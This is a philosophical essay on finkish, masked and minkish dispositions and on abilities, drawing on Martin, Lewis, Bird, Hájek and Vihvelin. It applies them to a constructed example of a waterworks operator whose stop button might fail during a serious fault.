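# Finkish and masked abilities: is an operator's override real if it would fail when needed?

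## What are finks and masks, and what do they have to do with overrides?

In metaphysics, a disposition is a property of responding in a certain way to a certain trigger. Fragility is the usual example, because a fragile glass breaks when something hits it. A fink removes a disposition when its trigger arrives, before the response can occur. A mask blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. Philosophers developed these ideas in the 1990s while arguing over how to define a disposition. The ideas also bear on overrides, which are an operator's acts of stopping, reversing or taking over what an automated system is doing. Most overrides go unused for long stretches, so people who rely on one are relying on a belief about what would happen if somebody tried it.

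In a constructed example, an operator at a waterworks watches an automated line that adds a chemical to the drinking water. A controller reads the sensors and sets the dose, and she has a stop button. Pressing it powers a motor that closes the dosing valve, which takes about five seconds and needs power the whole time. She tests the button every Monday, and the valve has always closed. But during a serious fault, with far too much chemical going into the water, the button would fail. Nobody at the works knows this, because no serious fault has occurred yet.

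### Dispositions and what would happen

Philosophers call the trigger of a disposition its stimulus and the response its manifestation. For the solubility of salt, the stimulus is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. An object can have a disposition that never manifests. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* describes a chunk of salt that somebody uses up in making hydrochloric acid. The salt was disposed to dissolve in water, even though it never did.

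This makes dispositions awkward to define. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts, Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule in the 1920s and 1930s that a thing put in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't settle whether anything that stays dry is soluble. A stop button that nobody has pressed during a fault is like the dry salt, so the waterworks couldn't use a rule of this kind to determine whether the button works.

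Philosophers therefore turned to conditionals about what would happen. According to the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed at a given time to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis.

On this analysis, if the valve on the dosing line would close if the operator pressed the button at noon, then the stop circuit has the disposition to close it at noon, and otherwise it does not. Her Monday tests are evidence for conditionals of this kind. The analysis fits the common practice of finding out what a thing is disposed to do by trying it, but it runs into trouble when trying the thing changes it.

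### Finks

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), though David Lewis reports in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that it had already circulated by word of mouth for years. Martin's example is an electrical wire attached to a machine he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. In the first version of the example, the wire is dead. The machine detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire and at that instant makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts (Martin, quoted in Hájek, *Minkish dispositions*). So the wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, yet it is dead while untouched.

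Martin then set the machine to a "reverse cycle". Now the wire is live, and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false. This is the version that matters for overrides, because it describes a working device that stops working when somebody tries to use it. The opening version would not be a problem for an operator, because a dead button that became live when she pressed it would still stop the line. Lewis called a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test".

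One objection is about timing. If the machine takes a moment to act, current flows during that moment, so the wire does conduct. If the machine acts instantly, the case is so unlike ordinary ones that nobody should trust their intuitions about it. Lewis answered by choosing a response that takes time. He replaced the flow of any current at all with a flow of a certain wattage for a certain duration, say enough to electrocute someone. A fast machine can stop that process partway through without acting instantly. Lewis pointed out that the electro-fink on its reverse cycle could then be just a sensitive, fast-acting circuit-breaker. He added that the disposition to *begin* the process survives, since the breaker acts only once current has started to flow.

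Another critic might reply that a thing like the wire has only a compound disposition, to be live and also to go dead on contact, and that describing half of it on its own is misleading. Lewis answered with the example of a glass that is intrinsically identical to every other glass from its production line. A sorcerer who likes the glass has done nothing to it, but if anyone ever strikes it, he will at once cast a spell that toughens it and stops it from breaking. The glass would not break if struck, but only because the sorcerer would intervene, not because of any feature of the glass. An unprotected glass from the same line is plainly fragile. Lewis held that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, so he concluded that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too.

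The spell would remove the glass's causal basis for fragility, which is the property that, together with the blow, would cause the breaking. Lewis built his reformed analysis around what a thing would do if it kept that basis long enough. He also noticed that a thing can lose a causal basis without losing the disposition. A glass might lose one basis for fragility on impact and gain another in the same instant, and then it would still break. Similarly, a backup circuit can take over when the main one fails. Something counts as a fink on the stop button only if it removes the working connection and nothing replaces that connection in time.

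### Masks

*How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston 1992), published two years before Martin's paper, describes another way that an object can have a disposition while the matching conditional is false. When a fragile glass cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. Packing inside the cup prevents the deformation, so the cup survives a hard knock. The glass is still as fragile as before, and Johnston said that the packing masks its fragility. The same passage describes an angel, much like Lewis's sorcerer, who makes a cup shatterproof as it begins to fall. Johnston called this altering rather than masking because the cup itself changes.

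Most later writers use the example of a poison and its antidote, which Alexander Bird introduced in 1998 and restated in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004). A person swallows a fatal dose of poison but survives because she has also taken an antidote that changes her physiology. The poison in her stomach is chemically unchanged, and it keeps both its disposition to kill and the causal basis of that disposition.

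According to Bird, a disposition manifests in the normal way when its causal basis in the object works together with certain further conditions, mostly in the object's surroundings. A fink removes the basis, while an antidote, Bird's word for a mask, interferes with the further conditions. A fink also has to act between the stimulus and the response, whereas someone can take an antidote long before the poison. A mask can even be present if the stimulus never arrives. In Turyn's *On dispositional masks*, bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even though nobody ever drops the glass. Masks also come in degrees, since bubble wrap may let a glass crack but not shatter.

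Masks are common. *Teleological Dispositions* quotes Michael Fara's examples of street noise that keeps a tired man awake and car brakes that stop a rubber cylinder from rolling down a slope.

Lewis doubted that masks show anything about dispositions in general. He thought a careful definition of a poison would say that it kills if someone swallows it *without its antidote*. He suspected that choosing between this definition and talk of masking was mostly a choice between two ways of describing the same facts. Bird replied that nobody can write the careful definition out in full, because nobody can list every antidote in advance. He also argued that a disposition qualified in this way can fail to explain a death. Suppose a man takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and a cobra then bites him. He dies, because dimercaprol does nothing against snake venom. The venom's plain disposition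 to kill explains his death, but a disposition to kill "in the absence of any antidote to any poison" cannot, because he had taken one.

For an override, Bird's worry about the endless list seems the more serious of the two. The waterworks would be wise to list the conditions under which the button won't stop the line, but the fault that matters may well be one that nobody thought to include.

### The stop button, finked and masked

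Martin, Lewis, Johnston and Bird wrote about the metaphysics of ordinary objects. Applying their distinction to a control room extends their work, and the details below are from the constructed example.

Suppose that a serious fault sets off every alarm and pump on the site, putting the electrical supply under heavy load. When the operator presses the button, the valve motor starts, and the extra current it draws trips a breaker in the stop circuit. The motor loses power when the valve has barely moved. This is a fink, because the button had a sound connection to the motor until her pressing it broke the connection. The breaker trips within one second, while the valve needs five seconds to close, and Lewis relied on this kind of gap in his answer about timing. The operator would hear the motor start and then stop. On Mondays the supply is under normal load and the breaker holds.

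Suppose instead that the wiring is robust and no breaker trips. The controller normally stops sending commands when the stop signal comes through, but the fault has left it repeating its last command, which was to open the valve. The operator presses the button, the signal reaches the motor, and the valve begins to close. Then the controller's command arrives and the valve opens again. This is a mask, because the connection from button to motor is intact but something else cancels its effect, as the antidote cancels the effect of the poison. If the valve got halfway closed between commands, the mask would be partial, and the overdose would be smaller but would still happen.

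The water is no safer in one case than in the other, but the distinction matters for explaining and repairing the failure. Turyn argues that a finkish disposition fails to manifest because the object has lost it, while a masked one fails to manifest because something interrupted the causal chain that would have led to the response. In the breaker case, an engineer has to protect the stop circuit. In the controller case, improving the stop circuit wouldn't help, because the problem is what the controller can do to the valve afterwards.

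The verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. Turyn notes that a glass inside bubble wrap keeps its disposition to break, while the glass and wrap as one object have no such disposition. At the waterworks, the stop circuit, meaning the button, wires and motor, likewise keeps its disposition to close the valve throughout the controller fault. The dosing line as a whole, controller included, has no disposition to stop when she presses the button during that fault. A contractor who certifies the circuit and an operator who depends on the line could both be right about what they are describing.

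Bird allows that some cases between finking and masking may be hard to classify. He imagines an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If the man takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid as soon as someone annoys him, he has finked his own irascibility; if he bites his tongue, he has masked it. Software will often fall between these extremes, because a program that ignores a signal can look the same from the control desk as one that has deleted the instruction for obeying it.

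Some philosophers reject the verdicts this argument depends on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in packing is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not simply when struck. With the disposition described that way, the simple conditional analysis gives the right answer. Hájek agrees with them on this, but he separates two claims that most writers treat as one. He grants that the wire on the reverse cycle is live and that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but he denies that the wire is disposed to conduct when something touches it, because the machine would prevent it. On his view, the everyday word "live" does not mean the same as the philosopher's formula, which specifies a stimulus and a response. Applied to the waterworks, this would let someone say truly both that the stop button works and that the line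 is not disposed to stop if the operator presses it during a serious fault. A safety inspector who was told only that the button works would have reason to feel misled.

### Two halves of an override

So far we have assumed that the operator presses the button at the right time. Her capacity to override the line depends on both the machine's disposition to stop when it receives the signal and her own ability to send the signal when she has reason to.

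Lewis discussed pairs of this kind. He wrote that he and a certain yellow disc are disposed so that, if they came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We can attribute this disposition to the disc, to Lewis, or to both as a system, and ordinarily the choice makes no difference. But suppose that meeting the disc would make Lewis lose his disposition to respond, while the disc stayed the same. Then his disposition is finkish, while the disc's disposition to influence him is not, although it can't manifest because he would no longer be disposed to respond. Lewis used this distinction to address Saul Kripke's thought experiment about "killer yellow", a shade that kills anyone who sees it before they can have the sensation.

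The dosing line can fail in the same one-sided way. Its stop circuit might work and its controller might respond correctly to stop commands, but the fault that makes a stop necessary could leave the operator no chance to send one, and an inspection of the machine would not reveal the problem.

Her half is also a different sort of property, an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* defines an ability as relating an agent to an action, whereas a disposition can belong to an object such as a glass. Abilities have their own conditional analysis, on which someone has the ability to do something just in case she would do it if she tried. The stimulus here is her trying, which comes before the signal. She has to notice the fault and decide to press the button before its wiring has anything to respond to.

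The same entry distinguishes specific abilities from general ones. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability, which she keeps even when she is not serving. Aristotle attributed to the Megarians the view that a man can build only while he is building, and he thought it plainly wrong.

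When nothing is wrong, the operator is like the player at the service line. The button is within reach, the circuit and controller are working, and if she pressed now, the valve would close. She does not lack the ability merely because she is sitting still. But the button is there for serious faults, and in a serious fault pressing it would not close the valve, either because the press itself cuts the circuit or because the emergency disables her override before she tries (an emergency-triggered loss). Lewis would call the sorcerer's glass fragile until the moment it is struck. Does the operator likewise have the ability to override the line now, while nothing is wrong?

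## Is the override removed by the attempt or by the emergency?

Whether the operator can now override the line depends partly on what would later disable her override. In the breaker example, her own press of the button would disable it. Even during a fault, the stop circuit is intact until the motor starts drawing current. In a different case, a power surge blows a fuse in the stop circuit and scrambles the controller, which opens the dosing valve all the way. Two minutes later, an alarm sounds because there is too much chemical in the water. The operator now has a reason to press the button, but it has been dead for two minutes and would be dead whether or not she pressed it.

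This is an emergency-triggered loss, so the operator could be warned of it before she presses the stop button. Suppose the control desk has a lamp that stays lit while the stop circuit is complete. In the surge case the lamp would go out at once, perhaps early enough for her to reach a hand valve, whereas in the breaker case it would stay lit until she pressed the button.

### A precursor that causes both

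Lewis briefly considered this structure in *Finkish Dispositions*. He wanted a disposition that would be gone by the time its stimulus arrived, without any instantaneous causation, so he imagined a thing that "would somehow see s coming", where s is the stimulus. An earlier event, a precursor, causes both the stimulus and the loss of the disposition. At the waterworks, the precursor is the surge, which leads to the press through the alarm and disables the circuit through the fuse.

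Lewis wanted counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, but he saw that a defender could answer this one. Suppose nobody presses the button at noon. To work out what would have happened if somebody had, the defender keeps everything before noon as it actually was. There was no surge, so the fuse is whole and the valve would have closed. The circuit has the disposition and the conditional is true, as the analysis predicts. Lewis didn't contest this answer and turned to finks that interrupt a slow process partway through.

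So the precursor case was little use to him as a counterexample, because "If she pressed now, the line would stop" is true and the circuit does have the disposition. This is a problem for somebody who relies on the button, because both can hold even though the button fails whenever a surge gives her a reason to use it.

### Reading conditionals backwards

A colleague might object that the operator presses the button only in the Monday test or in a fault. Today is not Monday, so if she were pressing it now, it would be because there had been a surge, and the valve would stay open. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking, because it runs from a supposed event back to the causes it would have needed.

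Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gave the example of two men who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if Jim asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought either conclusion can be right in a suitable context, but he took the first, that Jack would refuse, as standard. He observed that people slip back to it as soon as the special argument for the second is over.

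On the standard reading, we keep the actual past, make the supposition true with as little change as possible, and let events follow the actual laws of nature. Lewis allowed a short transition just before the supposed event, since nobody can strike a match that is a foot from the striking surface without first moving it. Similarly, the operator's hand needs a second or so to reach the button, but pressing it doesn't require a surge two minutes earlier.

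Lewis backed this up by ranking possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone, by their closeness to the actual world. Large, widespread violations of natural law count most heavily against a world. Losing a perfect match with actual history counts next most, followed by small, local violations of law. Rough similarity counts for little or nothing. In one world the operator presses at noon because a few extra neurons fire a second beforehand. In another she presses at noon because there was a surge at 11:58. Each world needs one small violation, but the first is closer to the actual world because it matches actual history for almost two minutes longer, and the valve closes in it.

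Kit Fine had raised an objection to Lewis's theory that also involved a button. If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world in which some small change prevented the holocaust would seem much more like ours, so the theory appeared to make the conditional false. Lewis replied using his ranking, and set the case in the last days of Nixon's presidency, with the whole command system working. Preventing the holocaust would take a second small violation of law and gain only rough similarity, so the missiles launch in the closest worlds. Lewis also mentioned worlds in which Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, had already disconnected the button, but did not count them among the closest. Suppose, going beyond Lewis, that Haig had a standing plan to disconnect it as soon as Nixon looked desperate enough to use it. On a calm afternoon, it would still be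 true that pressing the button would launch the missiles, because a few neurons firing by chance could have moved Nixon's finger without any sign of desperation. But the truth of that conditional would be a poor reason to think that he could launch them in a crisis.

Other philosophers dispute Lewis's theory. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases it fails to deliver the asymmetry between past and future that Lewis wanted. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, defends a theory on which people can use forward and backward conditionals together. One of his backward examples is that if Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952. The waterworks doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the colleague is asking about a press prompted by a surge, and the defender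 of the simple analysis is asking about an unprompted one.

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer 2019) offers a way to separate the two questions without ranking possible worlds. A causal Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities that give the strength of each influence. Observing an event provides evidence about its causes and effects, but bringing it about by intervention provides no evidence about its usual causes, so the analyst deletes the arrows leading into it. Gebharter and Fischer treat a disposition as a pattern of cause and effect in which, in certain circumstances, an intervention that brings about the stimulus raises the probability of the response.

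Suppose, with invented figures, that a surge occurs on one day in a thousand and always blows the fuse. Leave the Monday tests aside, and suppose that the operator otherwise presses only after a surge. An engineer who picks a day at random and has her press, which the notation writes as do(press), should expect the following:

P(valve closes | do(press)) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

If he reads through the log of her unscheduled presses instead, he finds a surge before each of them:

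P(valve closes | press) = 0

And if he makes the surge part of the circumstances, it no longer matters whether he arranges the press or merely observes it:

P(valve closes | do(press), surge) = 0

The water supply depends on the last of these figures, and making surges rarer does not improve that figure. If surges came once in a million days, the first figure would rise to 0.999999, but the last would still be zero.

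### Why both verdicts can be true

"If she pressed now, the line would stop" is true, while "if there were a fault and she pressed, the line would stop" is false. These judgments are consistent because, unlike the claim that every press stops the line, a true conditional about what would happen can become false when a condition is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Goodman's example of a match that would have lit if somebody had struck it, but not if somebody had struck it in a room without oxygen.

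The usual explanation is that each conditional is about the closest worlds in which its own supposition is true. Write f(w, p) for the set of worlds most similar to world w in which p is true. "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true at w when q is true in every member of f(w, p). On a quiet day at the waterworks, f(w, press) contains only worlds without a fault, and the valve closes in all of them. The worlds in f(w, fault and press) are less similar to w, and none of them belongs to the first set. The valve can stay open in all of these worlds without making the conditional about pressing alone false.

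Lewis called this feature of conditionals variable strictness, and *Finkish Dispositions* depends on it. If someone struck the sorcerer's glass, the glass would lose the property that makes it fragile. But if someone struck it and it kept that property, it would break. The second supposition is more far-fetched than the first, and both conditionals are true.

Some philosophers prefer a strict analysis, on which a conditional covers every possibility the speakers are taking into account. In Warmbrōd's 1981 version, mentioning the room without oxygen brings new possibilities into the conversation, so speakers judge the two sentences about the match against different sets of possibilities. The effect of order is one piece of evidence for such views. Schwarz, in *Reversible Sobel Sequences*, considers the claims that there would have been war if the US had destroyed its nuclear weapons in 1965,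 and peace if every country had. Someone who hears them in that order can accept both, but someone who starts with the claim about every country will find the claim about the US doubtful at best.

The same thing is likely to happen in a control room. Once an engineer points out that the line wouldn't stop during a fault, "it would stop if she pressed" sounds wrong, or at least seems to need the qualifier "on a normal day". A safety reviewer would therefore do well to ask about the fault first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate between the two analyses as ongoing, but the plain conditional doesn't imply on either analysis that the button would work in a fault.

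This is why the plain conditional is weak evidence of control. While the line is running well, the closest possible cases in which the operator presses the button are ones where she does so on a whim, when no override is needed. If the button would fail even then, that is strong evidence against her control, because it would be unlikely to work in a fault.

### Five structures

In a fink, a mask or an emergency-triggered loss, the operator presses and the valve stays open. In two other structures from Lewis's paper, the valve closes even though the operator did not have the override beforehand. The table applies all five structures to the dosing line.

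| Structure | Example on the dosing line | During the fault, before she presses | If she then presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt-triggered fink | The motor's extra current trips a breaker on the overloaded supply | The stop circuit is sound | The breaker cuts the circuit and the valve stays open |
| Mask | The controller keeps repeating its command to open the valve | The stop circuit is sound | The valve starts to close, then opens again |
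| Emergency-triggered loss | The surge that causes the overdose also blows the stop circuit's fuse | The stop circuit is dead | Nothing happens |
| Finkish lack | The software reserves the stop command for supervisors, but grants it to anyone who presses during an alarm | She has no permission to stop the line | Permission arrives at once and the valve closes |
| Outside help | The button has no working connection, but a supervisor watches her by camera and can close the valve remotely | She cannot stop the line herself, but he can | He sees her press and closes the valve |

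A finkish lack is the reverse of a finkish disposition: the thing doesn't yet have the disposition, but the stimulus would supply it in time for the response, as in the first version of the electro-fink. In the table, the operator already has the wiring and lacks only the permission. Lewis discussed such partial lacks because an early draft of his analysis would have counted a glass as fragile when it had only one of the two properties it needed to break and would gain the other when struck. Under his final version, a thing has a disposition only if the properties it already has would be enough, together with the stimulus and outside conditions, to cause the response.

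By that standard the operator doesn't have the override until she presses. Hájek would disagree, because he holds that the dead wire on the electro-fink *is* disposed to conduct when something touches it, since the touch would change it. For the water, it matters more whether the permission arrives soon enough. Lewis noted that a property acquired after a stimulus has ended can still work with the stimulus's after-effects. A slow grant of permission therefore does no harm if the software stores her press for a second or two. Otherwise, she has to know to press again.

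Lewis illustrated outside help with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Anyone who messes with Willie gets hurt, so Willie looks dangerous. Lewis concluded that the disposition belongs to the brother, because the brother has the properties that would do the damage. The operator with the dead button is in Willie's position. The line would stop if she pressed the button during a fault, but not if the supervisor were at lunch, even though she and her button would be unchanged.

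But help from others doesn't always disqualify an override. Lewis pointed out that HIV, to simplify slightly, kills by disabling the body's defences against other infections, which then cause death, and people rightly call it a lethal virus. A stop button might likewise work by ringing for a technician who closes the valve by hand. If the works always keeps a technician on duty for this, it seems reasonable to say that the operator and technician together have the override. In the table, by contrast, the supervisor's help depends on who happens to be watching.

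Real machines may be harder to classify. Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, discusses a fail-safe mechanism that uses boron rods to control a uranium pile. She is inclined to say that the mechanism changes the larger system of pile and rods, because it rearranges that system's parts, though one might object that it is no fink because it leaves the uranium itself unchanged. She concludes that Lewis's reformed analysis still fails for masks and for *mimickers*, which produce the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. The available defences either fail or threaten to make his amendments redundant, so it would be unwise to expect one better-worded conditional to replace the table.

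### Minkish dispositions

Hájek thinks finks are needlessly exotic, since even an ordinary object can have a disposition when the matching conditional is false. He calls a disposition *minkish* if a thing has it but might not display it in response to the stimulus. This can happen by chance. A glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck is fragile, but it might survive, and Hájek infers that it is false that the glass *would* break. It can also happen because the stimulus is unspecific. Another glass has a strong spot, perhaps a tenth of its surface, where a blow does no harm. "Struck" doesn't specify where, so this glass might survive too. Changing "would break" to "would probably break" helps with the first glass but not the second, which would probably survive a blow to the strong spot.

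Not everyone accepts the step from "might not" to "it is false that it would". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker disagreed about whether two worlds can be equally close to the actual one. If two worlds can't be equally close, then either the glass would break if struck or it would not, even if nobody can tell which. Hájek replies by supposing that someone does strike the glass and it survives by luck. It is then plainly false that it would break if struck, though it was fragile all along. He uses the same case against Lewis's reformed analysis, which requires the blow and the glass's own properties to cause the breaking, because in this case the glass doesn't break.

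The dosing line could have both kinds of minkishness. A relay in the stop circuit might fail at random on one press in ten. And "serious fault" is as unspecific as "struck". The button might work in nine kinds of serious fault but fail in the tenth, a surge.

The second example doesn't need a new row in the table, because once someone specifies the tenth kind of fault, the failure turns out to be an emergency-triggered loss. The relay is harder to place, since when it fails nothing has removed the connection or cancelled its effect. Even so, chance is better treated as something that can affect every row than as a sixth structure. The breaker might trip on only some presses, and the supervisor might be watching on only some days. The table sorts cases by what removes, blocks or supplies the response, while minkishness is about whether the response is certain to follow.

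### Is it just an unreliable button?

A sceptic might say that the relay and the fuse are two ways for a button to be unreliable, and that neither has anything to do with finks. The usual definition of a fink supports this about the fuse. Toby Handfield writes in *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) that a fink acts "conditional on the occurrence of the stimulus". His example is his own readiness to douse a flammable object with water before it can catch fire. The surge blows the fuse whether or not anybody presses the button, so if the stimulus is the press, a loss triggered by the emergency is not finkish.

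The override becomes finkish if the fault counts as part of the stimulus. Hájek recommends including the environment in the description of a stimulus, so we can treat the stimulus as a surge followed by a press and apply Lewis's reformed analysis. On a quiet day the fuse is whole, and if it stayed whole through a surge and then a press, the valve would close. On this analysis, the circuit is therefore disposed to close the valve after a surge and a press. But the surge would blow the fuse, so the disposition would vanish as soon as the stimulus began. Hájek would deny that the circuit has this disposition at all, because it wouldn't in fact respond.

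This move needs a limit, or any failure could count as finkish. A button that lightning would destroy is finkish with respect to "lightning, then a press". A serious fault is different because the works installed the button for such faults, so a fault followed by a press is its intended use.

Calling the override "unreliable" also obscures what the fuse has in common with a fink, since in both cases the failure comes with the occasion for use. Suppose one button has the chancy relay but a protected fuse, so it works on nine presses in ten, with or without a surge. A second has a perfect relay and the vulnerable fuse. With a surge on one day in a thousand, the second would work on 99.9 per cent of days, so anyone comparing averages would choose it. It would also pass a year of Monday tests on quiet days, while the first button has only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing all 52 (0.9 to the power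 of 52). But in a surge the first button works nine times in ten and the second never does. A better relay would fix the first button, but the second needs a power supply that the surge can't reach, because even a more expensive button on the same circuit would fail in a surge.

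## Do theories of dispositions say that the operator still has the ability?

Suppose a serious fault has begun at the waterworks and the operator is reaching for the stop button. The line won't stop, because the breaker will trip, the controller will reopen the valve, or the surge has already blown the fuse. On the simple conditional analysis, she is therefore unable to stop it. Lewis and later philosophers wanted theories that distinguish a thing that lacks a disposition from a thing that has one but is interfered with, and their theories differ in what they imply about her button. These implications are inferences from their work, since they were not writing about operators.

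### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis gives his replacement for the simple analysis near the end of *Finkish Dispositions*. Broken into parts, it holds that a thing x is disposed at time t to respond to a stimulus s with a response r if and only if there is some property B, and some later time t′, such that:

1. B is intrinsic to x, and x has it at t.
2. If s happened to x at t, and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r.
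3. That joint cause would be *x-complete*: it would include every property intrinsic to x that the response needs, though it could leave out things outside x.

A property is intrinsic if a thing has it in itself, whatever its surroundings. Having an unbroken wire between the button and the motor is an intrinsic property of the stop circuit, but being next to a working controller isn't. The restriction to intrinsic properties protects Lewis's principle about duplicates, though he accepted that it could have surprising consequences. For example, if negative charge turned out to involve the state of some surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. He preferred that risk to calling Willie the weakling dangerous because of his brother.

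The second part, which deals with finks, concerns what would happen if x kept B for as long as the response takes (five seconds for the valve). Lewis considered holding everything inside the thing fixed instead, but saw that this would be too much, because a struck glass whose intrinsic character didn't change at all would not bend or vibrate, and so wouldn't break. Similarly, a stop circuit in which nothing could change would carry no current.

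An earlier draft required only that x would give the response if it kept B, which let in properties unrelated to the response. Suppose a sturdy glass would turn fragile when struck. It would then break if it were struck and kept its colour, so its colour would count as a basis for fragility. Lewis therefore required B to help *cause* the breaking. He also required the cause to be complete, to exclude cases where part of what is needed is missing, such as the permission on the dosing line.

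Let x be the stop circuit and B its connection from button to motor. In the breaker case, the valve would close if the circuit kept the connection for five seconds after she pressed the button. So the circuit has the disposition to close the valve, and the breaker only makes that disposition finkish. In the surge case, the blown fuse has already broken the connection, so the circuit no longer has the disposition it had before the surge.

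Lewis noticed that one thing can be disposed to break if struck and also disposed not to break if struck, provided that one of the dispositions is finkish. He found this odd consequence of his analysis unobjectionable. The stop circuit on the overloaded supply seems to have such a pair of dispositions. Its connection disposes it to close the valve when the operator presses stop, and its breaker disposes it to go dead and leave the valve open. If an engineer told the operator only that the circuit was disposed to close the valve, the engineer would be right by Lewis's analysis, but the operator would still be unable to close the valve.

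### The trouble with masks

In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser imagines a sorcerer who would cover the glass with a protective coating if anyone struck it, instead of toughening it with a spell. The glass would keep everything that makes it fragile, as Lewis's analysis requires, but it still wouldn't break. The analysis therefore implies that the glass is not disposed to break, while most philosophers in this debate would say that it is.

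The controller creates the same difficulty. During the fault, the circuit keeps its connection but the valve doesn't stay closed, so on Lewis's analysis the circuit lacks the disposition. Yet it had the disposition on Monday, and Monday's circuit and today's are duplicates, with the same wires in the same condition. This is awkward for Lewis in particular, because he required the basis to be intrinsic. Whether the basis and the press would keep the valve closed depends partly on what else is sending commands to the valve.

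Lewis's solution, as with poisons and antidotes, was to describe the stimulus more carefully. Hájek explains that philosophers call Lewis's approach "two-step". The first step translates an everyday word such as "poison" into a stimulus and a response, and the second analyses the disposition to give that response to that stimulus. Lewis dealt with masks in the first step. For the button, the stimulus would become a press *without an opposing command*. The circuit has that disposition during the controller fault, but the operator needs the valve to close despite the opposing command.

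Schlosser proposes repairing the analysis instead. He argues that in ordinary talk we presume that a stimulus affects a thing's causal basis only by joining with it to produce the response. So we should ask what would happen if the stimulus and the basis were otherwise independent. A sorcerer who removes the basis when someone strikes the glass violates that independence, and without him the glass would break. For finks, this gives the same results as Lewis's wording, and Schlosser argues that a similar further change handles masks.

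If a repair of this kind succeeds, the theory implies that the circuit in the controller case is disposed to close the valve, just as it is in the breaker case. This seems to describe the circuit correctly, but it means that the repaired theory ascribes the disposition in a case where pressing the button would do no good.

### The wiring is not part of the operator

So far we have applied Lewis's analysis only to the circuit, but in 2004 Kadri Vihvelin adapted it to people, so we can also apply it to the operator. Vihvelin is one of the philosophers often called new dispositionalists, who treat abilities as dispositions in order to defend free will. Her formula, quoted in full in Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, is similar to Lewis's. An agent has the ability to do something if she has an intrinsic property B such that, if she chose or tried to do it and kept B long enough, her choosing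 or trying and her having B would together be a complete cause of her doing it, as far as her intrinsic properties are concerned.

For the operator, B consists of things like her eyesight, her training and a working arm. She keeps all of these when the breaker trips, but the line keeps running when she tries to stop it, so by this formula she is unable to stop it. The clause that preserved the circuit's disposition doesn't help her, because it holds fixed only what is inside x. The breaker finks the circuit's disposition but only masks the operator's ability, since everything in her that makes her able is still there and something outside her defeats it.

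Vihvelin later distinguished *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a person's intrinsic properties, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings. The operator keeps her narrow ability through all three faults but lacks the wide one. This seems a fair description, but an override is a power over something outside her, so the narrow ability alone won't keep the water safe.

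One could instead treat the operator and the circuit as one thing. The connection is then inside x, and the breaker is a fink again. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) allows for dispositions that depend on more than one object. A key, for example, opens a lock because of properties that the key and the lock have between them. An override seems similar, since it depends on a person and a circuit that fit together.

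Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, place B inside the agent and count equipment among the conditions. For the ability to play the violin, B includes the player's skills and beliefs, while the conditions include her decision to play and a violin at hand. Whether the operator has the ability therefore depends on what the conditions include. If they include a sound fuse, as they include the violin, she counts as having the ability even after the surge, because she would stop the line if she had a sound fuse and decided to press. But Sekatskaya and Schurz want an account of abilities that come with an opportunity to use them, so they would presumably require a sound fuse to actually be there.

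### Ordinary conditions

Choi tried to keep the simple conditional but restrict the situations in which it has to hold. According to his 2008 account, which Whittle quotes, a thing has an everyday disposition such as fragility if and only if it would give the right response to the right stimulus *under ordinary conditions*. These are conditions outside the thing that are ordinary for people who have the concept of that disposition. Packing material is not among the ordinary conditions for fragility, so a glass is still fragile when packing would keep it from breaking. If a mask were common enough to be an ordinary condition, a glass that it kept from breaking would not be fragile on this account.

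Whittle doubts that our concepts are detailed enough to exclude every mask. Suppose scientists discover a factor that stops a fragile material from breaking in a small percentage of cases. Nobody's present concept of fragility excludes that factor, so the conditions would seem ordinary, but the material still wouldn't break. We could sharpen the concept after each discovery, but she questions whether anyone could ever have one that excludes all possible masks.

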